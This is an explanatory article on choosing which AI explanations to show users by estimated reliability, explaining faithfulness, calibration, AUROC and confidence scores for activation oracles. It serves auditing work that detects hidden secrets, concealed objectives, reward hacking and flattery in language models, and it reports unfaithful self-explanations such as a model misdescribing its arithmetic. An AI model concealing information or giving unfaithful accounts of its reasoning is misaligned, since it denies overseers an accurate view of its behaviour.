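# Selecting which AI explanations to show people, based on estimated reliability

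## What is selected, and what reliable means

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system produced it, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan application or how a chatbot arrived at a sum. Software can now generate explanations automatically and in bulk, but many are wrong, and some of the wrong ones read very well. Selecting explanations means estimating how likely each candidate is to be correct and using that estimate to decide which ones to show a person. That person may be a loan officer, a doctor, or an auditor who examines a model for hidden faults.

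The volume of explanations is a constraint. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes a language model's internal state in English. The tool can produce a description at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes, and each description is about 500 tokens long. A 10,000-token transcript would therefore yield about five million tokens of explanation, roughly the length of forty novels. For transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, the researchers consider it impractical even to run the tool on every token, let alone read the output.

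### Three kinds of explanation

Feature scores are numbers that show how far each part of the input pushed the output, and in which direction. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan model that rejects an application because the applicant's income is too low. The income entry then has a score that counts against approval, and the other entries have their own scores.

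A free-text justification gives the reasons for an answer in sentences, usually written by the same language model that gave the answer. In a much-cited example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When they traced the computation inside the model, they found that one path had instead estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined its last digit, and the two were then combined.

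The third kind describes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. In a tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model describes an activation, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. They applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit, the word that would end the second line. An activation oracle is a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests oracles on models that conceal a secret word. In one example, the model never writes its secret word, "blue", so the oracle has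 to name it from the activations.

### True, faithful, plausible

Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is correct arithmetic but a wrong account of what it did. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the model's output, and an explanation can be true of the world without being faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that explicitly separates a sound argument for solving the task from an accurate description of the model's decision process.

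Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems right to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from faithfulness and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Plausibility also varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

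The table sets these properties beside the correctness of the model's answer. The first three cases come from Anthropic; the last is constructed.

| Case | Model's answer | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64, worked out in steps | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| 36 + 59, explained by carrying the 1 | Correct | Yes | No |
| Hard maths problem with an incorrect hint; the steps work backwards from the hint | Wrong | Yes | No |
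| Sound borrower refused a loan because of the first letter of her surname; the feature scores point to that letter | Wrong | No | Yes |

A correct answer is weak evidence that its explanation is faithful. A wrong answer can come with a fluent argument or, as Herrewijnen and colleagues also mention, with an entirely faithful account of how the model went wrong.

Which standard matters depends on the reader's job. A doctor deciding whether to act on a suggested diagnosis needs an argument that is true of the patient. An auditor who wants to know why a model refuses certain borrowers needs a faithful explanation. It is less clear whether plausibility belongs in the standard. Stradiotti and colleagues include it. In their benchmark experiments, an explanation counts as high-quality only if it is faithful, stable (the same prediction does not have conflicting explanations) and consistent with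 a reference list of relevant features. That makes sense for a loan officer, because the system withholds the prediction along with the explanation, and a refusal based on somebody's surname ought to go back to a human. But the auditor most needs to see the surname explanation, and a filter that rewards plausibility would tend to remove it.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use prediction as their proxy, because a faithful explanation should help an observer guess what the model will do on similar inputs. The free-text explanations of 18 models did fairly well on this test, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap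 between the observers' accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy.

In the same experiments, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers (themselves language models) to the wrong prediction. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped. A reader could not have detected this inconsistency from the first explanation alone, because the stated principle is reasonable.

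A more polished explanation can be less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined explanations in which a model generates a small edit to the input that is meant to change its decision. A prompt built around a rationale produced edits that were smaller and closer to the evidence a human would pick out, but less faithful, because they were worse at changing the decision.

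Readers who cannot check an answer must judge it mostly by how plausible it seems. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave participants eight hard exam problems each, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. They conclude that one-sided justifications persuade without informing, but their figures look somewhat more favorable to justifications. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding a justification raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points, while the reported rates imply a rise of only three to five points for wrong ones. With 25 people in each condition, the smaller rise could easily be noise. Even so, people in the justification group accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

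For descriptions of activations, truth and faithfulness partly merge, because the thing described is the model itself. The secret-word task is convenient because the experimenters know the word, so an oracle's answer is either right or wrong. Longer descriptions are harder to score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text the model had read, and found that claims about the text's general theme held up more often than specific details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. They could not check claims about the model's thinking in the same way. Before any scoring starts, somebody has to decide whether a description with the right theme but an invented source counts as correct, and whether to score the whole description or each claim in it.

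Reliability is the probability that an explanation is correct by a stated standard. The standard has to be given with the probability because the same free-text justification can be very likely to get the arithmetic right but quite unlikely to describe accurately how the model reached its answer.

### From candidates to what a person sees

A selection system generates candidate explanations, scores and ranks them, and shows those that score above a threshold. The candidates may come from one explainer run many times or from several explainers. The score may come from the explaining model (for instance, how often repeated samples agree), from a test against the model being examined, or from a separate classifier trained on human judgements.

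A rejector is a component that scores an explanation and withholds it if the score is too low. In Stradiotti and colleagues' design, a predictor makes the decision, an explainer computes the feature scores, and the rejector estimates the explanation's quality. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the user gets neither the decision nor the explanation and has to handle the case without the model. A higher threshold makes the system more cautious and leaves more cases to people.

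Ranking explanations helps choose which one to show, while a threshold helps decide whether to show any. Suppose a system has produced five explanations of why a model refused a request. Choosing among them only requires scores that put them in the right order. Deciding whether to show the best one also requires estimating how likely it is to be correct. If it has a 30% chance of being correct, it is probably wrong even though it is the best of the five.

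A system that only ranks explanations will always have one to show, even when every candidate is unreliable. If it only applies a threshold instead, it may show three incompatible explanations of the same refusal, and the reader has to decide between them.

### Confidence, calibration and coverage

A confidence score is a number that estimates an explanation's reliability. Scores are calibrated when they match how often explanations are correct, so about 80% of the explanations scored 80% are correct. Torrielli and colleagues explain that this matters for auditing because auditors compare scores with a threshold to decide whether to flag or release a model. If the scores are not calibrated, the threshold is in the wrong place, and auditors act on confident but incorrect answers or discard useful ones.

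Calibration alone is not enough for selection. If 60 of 100 explanations are correct and every explanation gets a score of 60%, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose between explanations. Evaluators therefore report a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, alongside calibration error.

Coverage is the share of explanations that the system shows, and selective accuracy is the share of shown explanations that are correct. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should also raise selective accuracy if the scores are informative about correctness.

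In a hypothetical example, an auditor has 100 explanations, each of a different case. By her chosen standard, faithfulness to the model, 60 are correct, but she does not know which. A filter keeps the 50 with the highest confidence scores, and 45 of those are correct.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Withheld | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

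Coverage is 50%, and selective accuracy is 90%, compared with 60% without the filter. The auditor reads half as many explanations and sees 5 incorrect ones instead of 40. She also loses 15 correct explanations, a quarter of the correct ones. How much this matters depends on their content. If one of them contained the only mention of a hidden fault, the 90% accuracy would do little to make up for losing it. The 5 incorrect explanations she still sees are confident errors, meaning that they scored high enough for the filter to show them. Because all 50 explanations passed the filter, passing it doesn't help her tell these 5 from the 45 correct ones.

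Real filters can be much harsher than the constructed one, which loses one in four correct answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report a secret-word test in which an oracle's unfiltered answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed on it raised accuracy to 94.3%, at a coverage of 19.4%. For every hundred items, the filter showed about 18 correct answers and one confident error, and hid about 28 correct answers, roughly three in five. Agreement is also unusually easy to check in this task, because the right answer is a single word and comparing ten samples takes no judgement.

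## How the accuracy of selection is measured

One pair of accuracy and coverage figures describes a filter at a single threshold. To choose a threshold or compare two confidence scores, an evaluator has to look at accuracy and coverage across the whole range of thresholds. Several measures are in common use because scores fail in different ways. A score can rank explanations correctly and still be far too high, or perform well on average but poorly on the few explanations that people are shown.

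All the measures use a confidence score $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $y_i$ for each explanation $i$. The label is 1 if the explanation is correct by the chosen standard and 0 if it is not. The ten explanations below are hypothetical, and each explains a different case.

| Rank | Confidence | Label | Accuracy from the top down to this rank | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 100% | 0.0025 |
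| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 100% | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 67% | 0.7225 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 75% | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 | 80% | 0.0900 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 | 67% | 0.3600 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1 | 71% | 0.2500 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 63% | 0.1600 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0 | 56% | 0.0900 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% | 0.0400 |

The third explanation is wrong and has a score of 0.85, so any filter that shows three or more explanations shows a confident error.

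### Order

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect explanation, in which the correct one has the higher score. Ties count half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect explanations, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The table has five of each, which makes 25 pairs. The correct explanations at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all five incorrect ones, those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.50 scores higher than three. That is 21 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.84.

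AUROC does not depend on how common correct explanations are, which is convenient for comparing methods but can badly mislead someone using the filter. If each incorrect explanation in the table occurred ten times, AUROC would still be 0.84, but a filter with a threshold of 0.70 would show four correct and ten incorrect explanations. An auditor looking for a rare fault faces a similar imbalance.

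AUROC also gives no special weight to the top of the list. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect explanations, AUROC is still 0.98 if an incorrect one ranks first and the rest are in perfect order.

### Calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from behaving like probabilities. The evaluator sorts the explanations into $B$ bins by score and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share that is correct:

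$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of explanations in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. With two bins of five, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the lower bin has 0.40 and 0.20. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.20, so ECE is 0.12.

The upper bin looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it contains the confident error, because the four correct explanations in the bin offset it. ECE also depends on the number of bins. With ten bins of one explanation each, it would be 0.35 on the same data.

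A constant score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero here but an AUROC of only 0.5. Correcting the calibration does not improve the ranking. Subtracting 0.04 from the top five scores and 0.20 from the others reduces ECE to zero, but the confident error still ranks third, with a new score of 0.81, and AUROC is still 0.84. When Torrielli and colleagues tested one activation oracle, the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of only 0.67, while a method with more than twice its calibration error reached 0.92.

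Calibration also transfers less well between models than ranking does. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studied confidence signals for the answers of eight open language models. A combined score fitted on one family of models usually kept most of its ranking ability when applied to another. But a score fitted on Google's Gemma-3 models had an ECE of 0.34 on the Olmo-3 models, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted on Olmo-3. A threshold chosen on one model may therefore correspond to a quite different level of reliability on another.

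The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.765, so the Brier score is 0.1765, compared with 0.25 if every explanation were scored 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the separation of correct from incorrect explanations, so a middling value is hard to interpret. Squaring makes the confident error conspicuous in a small sample like this one, where it accounts for 41% of the total. Among 1,000 explanations, the same error would add only 0.0007 to the Brier score.

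### Accuracy against coverage

The selective accuracy curve is closest to what a reader experiences. For each threshold $t$, the evaluator computes

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t],\qquad \text{selective accuracy}(t)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]}$$

and plots the second against the first. The fourth column of the table is this curve. At 50% coverage, four of the five explanations shown are correct, so selective accuracy is 80%. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 makes the filter stricter and its output worse: it now shows three explanations, and only two are correct.

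A single summary of the curve can hide such a dip. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which places a score on a scale where random order is 0 and perfect order is 1. In the example, accuracy averaged over the ten coverage levels is 0.728, compared with 0.500 for a random order and 0.823 for a perfect one. This gives a respectable ratio of 0.71, which doesn't reveal the problem in third place.

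The strict end of the curve matters most but is estimated from the fewest explanations. If 20 explanations pass a high threshold and all are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### Choosing one candidate per case

When a system has several candidates for the same case and shows only one, the evaluator can count how often the highest-scored candidate is correct. This top-1 accuracy needs a ceiling, because no score can pick out a correct explanation where none exists. For $K$ cases, with $c_{kj}$ and $y_{kj}$ as the score and label of candidate $j$ in case $k$:

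$$\text{top-1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{k,j^*(k)},\quad j^*(k)=\arg\max_j c_{kj},\qquad \text{best available}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_j y_{kj}$$

Suppose the ten explanations were two candidates for each of five cases, with scores paired as 0.95 and 0.60, 0.90 and 0.50, 0.85 and 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, and 0.40 and 0.20. The higher-scored candidate is correct in three of the five cases, or 60%. A random pick would be correct half the time on average, and the best possible selection would be correct in four cases, or 80%, because one case has no correct candidate. Selecting by score therefore achieves a third of the possible improvement over a random pick. Its one avoidable error is in the third case, where the incorrect explanation scored 0.85 and the correct one scored 0.80.

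Comparisons of accuracy gains can be badly wrong if they ignore how much room each model had to improve. Althoubi measured how much accuracy models gained when the most common of eight sampled answers replaced a single answer. On the main mathematics benchmark, models that reason at length before answering gained 1.1 percentage points and the others gained 3.5. But the reasoning models were already near 95% accuracy. Both groups achieved a quarter of the improvement still possible, calculated as $(\text{acc}_8-\text{acc}_1)/(1-\text{acc}_1)$.

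A high AUROC does not guarantee better choices. When AUROC is calculated over many different cases, it can be high just because scores are higher on easy cases, which does not help in choosing between two candidates for the same case. Althoubi used confidence signals to weight votes in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. The experiment did not cover withholding answers, where telling easy cases from hard ones is useful, but it gives a good reason to test a score on the decision it will be used for.

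### Where the labels come from

Every formula above depends on a label that someone has to supply. Tasks with a known answer, such as the secret-word task, give the cleanest labels.

Even exact labels count lucky guesses as correct. One Gemma-3 model got 38.6% of the questions right on a four-option science test, and Althoubi estimates that 53% of those correct answers were lucky guesses. The model's confidence cannot separate a lucky guess from a wrong one, so the highest expected AUROC for any score on that test is about 0.74 instead of 1. Checking against a known answer also shows only whether the model's answer is right, not whether its justification is faithful.

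Testing explanations on models whose workings are already known comes closer to settling whether the explanations are faithful. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks that other researchers had derived from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. They matched 163 components of these networks to the program steps they carry out, then had language models explain each component. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right role name from five options for 79% of components, but its free-text descriptions scored only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Success on these networks is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often explanations of a large, naturally trained model are correct.

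When nobody knows how a model really works, evaluators usually compare its explanations with a reference explanation that takes more computation. For feature scores, the reference can be exact Shapley values, which average the effect of each input over all combinations of the others. A loan application with 20 entries has about a million combinations, which can make the calculation too slow for everyday use. An evaluator can still do it for a sample of cases and compare the results with explanations from a faster method. This measures how well the faster method approximates the slower one. If the slower method describes the model incorrectly, a faster method that agrees with it perfectly is also wrong.

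Comparing text with a reference also requires a rule for deciding whether two passages match. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such rules with human labels on 450 answers. Most rules based on shared words or general similarity agreed poorly with people, and some were very sensitive to the cut-off for a match. Language models that compared the answer with the reference did best.

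Human ratings depend heavily on who gives them. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) hired crowd workers to rate written explanations. The workers' agreement was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trained research assistants reached 0.72, but they were rating informativeness and clarity. Ratings can show how plausible an explanation is to people like the raters and, if the raters are experts, perhaps whether it is true of the world. They cannot show whether it is faithful.

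### How well model graders agree with people

A language model can grade thousands of explanations for very little money, but whether it can replace a human grader seems to depend a lot on the information it is given. Khan and colleagues gave two models the correct description of each component to compare with the explainer's version. Agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.76 for single components and 0.80 for whole tasks. Two people agreed with each other at 0.83 and 0.96, respectively. The check covered only ten tasks, but its result is about the best in the recent literature.

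Without a reference, the grader has to be competent in the subject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students and three small language models whether answers to 40 competition maths problems were correct. When the models saw only the answer and had to reply at once, their agreement with the students, measured by kappa, was 0.07. It rose to 0.50 when they could also read a justification, and to 0.48 when they saw only the answer but could reason before replying.

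Evidence on subtler judgements is thinner. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ratings by people, but the 48 participants all rated six explanations of a single case. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) used 24 explanations of software failures and found that models matched people well on causes and suggested actions, but less well on brevity. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement with a legal expert about passages meant to justify court outcomes, and even that is uncertain because the study used only 30 documents.

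*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between model graders and a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.10), which implies only about a dozen data points, so this is weak evidence either way. Two of the three graders agreed closely with each other on trustworthiness (0.86), while the third agreed with neither. This pattern is more informative, because someone who used only the first two graders might have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

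A grader can also agree with people without measuring faithfulness. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 how closely each explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. For feature scores, its ratings correlated at 0.75 with stability, which is how well the features kept their order of importance when the input changed slightly. The ratings correlated at −0.13 with a test that removes the supposedly important features and measures the change in output. The researchers caution that one explanation method, SHAP, was both more stable and better rated than another, LIME, which may account for part of the correlation with stability. The prompt also named the explanation method, and differences between methods accounted for most of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may partly have been rating the methods' reputations.

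Santilli and colleagues show that label errors unrelated to the confidence score add noise without favoring any method, whereas errors correlated with the score distort AUROC systematically. In the ten-explanation example, if the grader marks the confident error correct because it is so fluent, AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.96 and selective accuracy at 50% coverage rises from 80% to 100%, even though the filter is no better than before. This kind of error is more likely when the same language model produces both the confidence score and the labels.

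### Length as a confound

Length can affect both the score and the label. A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer text tends to get a lower probability whatever its quality. Averaging per token does not fully solve the problem. Vashurin and colleagues found that models could then appear more confident in longer outputs. In translation, length had almost no bearing on quality, so this trend was a distortion, but in school maths, longer solutions were wrong more often. Their correction subtracts the part of the score that length predicts and, for tasks like school maths, adds back the part that reflects quality.

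Elaborate confidence scores sometimes do little better than a token count. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks. The number of generated tokens alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for their own method, which was the best. When they computed AUROC within ten length bins, so that only outputs of similar length were compared, the token count's AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. The AUROC of a method that needs five extra passes through the model fell by 0.09, and that of their own method fell by 0.02.

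A signal can depend on length even when this isn't obvious. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's maths solutions and got an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 when the effect of length was removed. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, and in all eight models it did worse on benchmarks other than the one used for fitting. A filter may reasonably use length where long reasoning indicates a hard problem, but its threshold probably won't work for a different kind of task.

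These studies concern answers and the reasoning that leads to them, but length can have the opposite relationship with ratings of explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), explanations with more words got higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.46) and from language models (0.51). The longer explanations may have been more informative, or the raters may have mistaken length for substance. If ratings like these are used as labels, a confidence score that rises with length will look accurate and one that falls with length will look inaccurate, even if neither separates correct explanations from incorrect ones.

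## Confidence taken from the model that explains

A selection system can take its confidence score from the model that wrote the explanation. This requires no second model and usually no labeled examples. Torrielli and colleagues compared five such scores on activation oracles, and people who work with free-text justifications use close variants of the same five.

The comparison uses the secret-word task from Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, in which a model hides a word. The researchers send this model a message such as "Hint me" and record its activations at the last ten tokens. They then add those activations to the oracle's own while the oracle answers a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle never receives the text itself.

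### Five scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes. The token probability of an answer word $a$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $x_t$, each given the text before it:

$$c_{\text{token}}=\prod_{t\in a}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The model has already computed these numbers, so the score takes almost no extra computation. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the mean log-probability of an answer's $m$ tokens, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, to reduce the effect of length. With or without this averaging, the score tends to be too low when an answer can be worded in several ways, because each wording gets only part of the probability.

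The agreement score avoids this by counting answers. The system asks the same question $k$ times with some randomness, finds the most frequent answer $\hat a$, and uses its share of the samples:

$$c_{\text{agree}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

Torrielli and colleagues used 20 samples. A setting called temperature controls how random the samples are. At 1.0 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at lower values it picks the most likely tokens more often.

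The other three scores involve a further prompt or a list. To get a written number, the researchers follow the answer with "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" and the oracle writes its reply. For label scoring, they ask for one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". They then compute the probability of each label and use, for instance, the probability of "very high" as the score, regardless of which label the oracle would write.

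Candidate scoring requires a list of possible answers. The researchers force each of the 20 secret words in turn as the oracle's answer, compute its token probability, and rescale the 20 probabilities so they add up to 1. The word with the highest rescaled probability becomes the answer, and that probability becomes the confidence score. Unlike the written number and the labels, this method can change the answer.

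### Results on the secret-word task

The experiment covered four oracles, two built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Google's Gemma models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Combining 20 secret words, 100 messages and three questions gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
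| Candidate scoring | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Token probability | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Agreement at temperature 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Written number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With candidate scoring, the most confident half of the answers was at least 90% correct on every oracle. Some of this accuracy comes from better answers as well as better scores. Candidate scoring was right 53% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle, while ordinary free-text answers were right 22% to 43%.

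The confidence number these oracles write does not help identify their correct answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle rated both its correct and its incorrect answer at 100%. The agreement score was 75% for the correct answer, with 15 of 20 samples giving the same word, and 10% for the incorrect one, with no word appearing more than twice.

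Label scoring uses much the same question and produces a usable signal. The most likely label is "very high" on almost every sample, so having the oracle write a label would be as uninformative as having it write a number. But the probability of "very high" still varies, and it tends to be higher when the answer is correct. On the two 27-billion-parameter oracles, label scoring was also the best calibrated of the scores in the table.

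Bauer and colleagues found something similar with yes/no questions. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was deferring to the user's opinion, one such oracle had an accuracy of 50%, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. They argue that earlier results on this task were poor largely because the threshold was badly placed. The threshold can't fully explain those results, because the earlier test by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, also reported an AUROC-type figure, and it was only 0.60. That test used just 20 prompts, though, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.83 may be mostly noise.

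More recent oracles seem to do well when read this way. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) scored prefilled answers on five tests for unwanted behaviors such as flattery and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training objective), and one oracle averaged 0.85. These tests measure how well an oracle detects a behavior, which is easier to pose as a fixed question than "what is this model hiding?" An oracle may also favor whichever option comes last, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then swaps the two words and averages the results.

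The ranking of the main methods is fairly stable within the secret-word task. When Torrielli and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the secret words, candidate scoring ranked first and the written number ranked last almost every time. But all four oracles follow the same training recipe, and every answer is a single word.

Accuracy also varies widely between secret words. With sampled answers, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "song" or "wave" in 300 attempts at each. An auditor who sees only a filter's average accuracy would not know that the oracle consistently misses some secrets.

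### Why a list helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose an oracle gives 40% of its probability to "secret", 25% to "password", 8% to the candidate "blue", 2% to the other 19 candidates combined, and the rest to other text. In free text it will most often write "secret", which it has picked up from the question. Candidate scoring counts only the 10% assigned to the listed candidates. "Blue" has 8 of those 10 percentage points, so the oracle's answer becomes "blue" with 80% confidence.

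The figures in this example are invented, but the effect, called surface form competition, is real. Every plausible string takes some probability away from the right answer. In the study, at least 98% of the incorrect free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. They were words like "secret", "password" or "yes", or were blank. On those same samples, candidate scoring found the secret word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Jakkli and colleagues had found weak evidence of this with multiple-choice questions about why a model changed its line of reasoning. Their oracle got 66% right and a language model that saw only the nearby text got 47%, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

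Suppose that the secret word is "amber", which isn't on the list. The oracle gives 8% to "amber", 1.6% to "gold" and 0.4% to the remaining candidates combined. Candidate scoring answers "gold", again with a confidence of 80%. Rescaling makes the candidates' probabilities add up to 1 even when the secret word isn't among them, so a wrong answer can get high confidence. The raw probabilities differ, at 8% for "blue" in the earlier example and 1.6% for "gold" here, so it may be worth keeping them next to the rescaled ones. Torrielli and colleagues always had the secret word on the list, so their results don't measure how often this failure would occur.

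Needing a list of candidate answers is a serious limitation for auditing. Someone looking for a hidden objective generally doesn't know what it is, and with a list of suspected objectives, the search can only test existing suspicions. The auditor also can't reliably build the list from the oracle's own free-text answers. In 44% to 64% of the samples, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word, so a list made from them would have left it out.

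Torrielli and colleagues consider this case, with neither candidates nor labels, the hardest and most important. They suggest that an auditor who checks the top answers by hand needs a good ranking more than calibrated probabilities. Token probability and agreement both provide such a ranking without labels, though it was rather weak on Gemma-2-9B.

### Agreement as a filter

Agreement is the natural choice when the answer has to be free text. Bauer and colleagues' filter required 80% agreement and reached 94.3% accuracy at 19.4% coverage. Lowering the threshold gradually increased coverage and reduced accuracy. Bauer and colleagues recommend the filter for any oracle that makes specific factual claims, since it requires no training.

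An 80% agreement threshold implies different reliability at different temperatures, because at low temperatures wrong answers can look as unanimous as right ones. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle in Torrielli and colleagues' study was right 22% of the time, but its samples mostly repeated each other, and the calibration error was 0.61. At 1.5, accuracy was about the same, but the calibration error fell to 0.05 and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75.

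Torrielli and colleagues calibrate confidence by choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few labeled cases. Five labeled secret words were enough to get close to the best calibration on the other words. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 depending on the oracle, and they recommend 1.0 when there are no labels. Ranking needs fewer samples than calibration. With three samples instead of 20, the Qwen3-8B oracle's AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, while its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.24.

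With more labels, an auditor can instead fit a curve that turns token probabilities into calibrated ones, which takes one generation per answer rather than 20. When the researchers split the samples at random, a standard logistic curve had a calibration error of only 0.02 on the Qwen3-8B oracle. The error was 0.13 when they fitted the curve on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten. The second figure is probably the better guide for an auditor, whose labeled cases are faults that people have already found.

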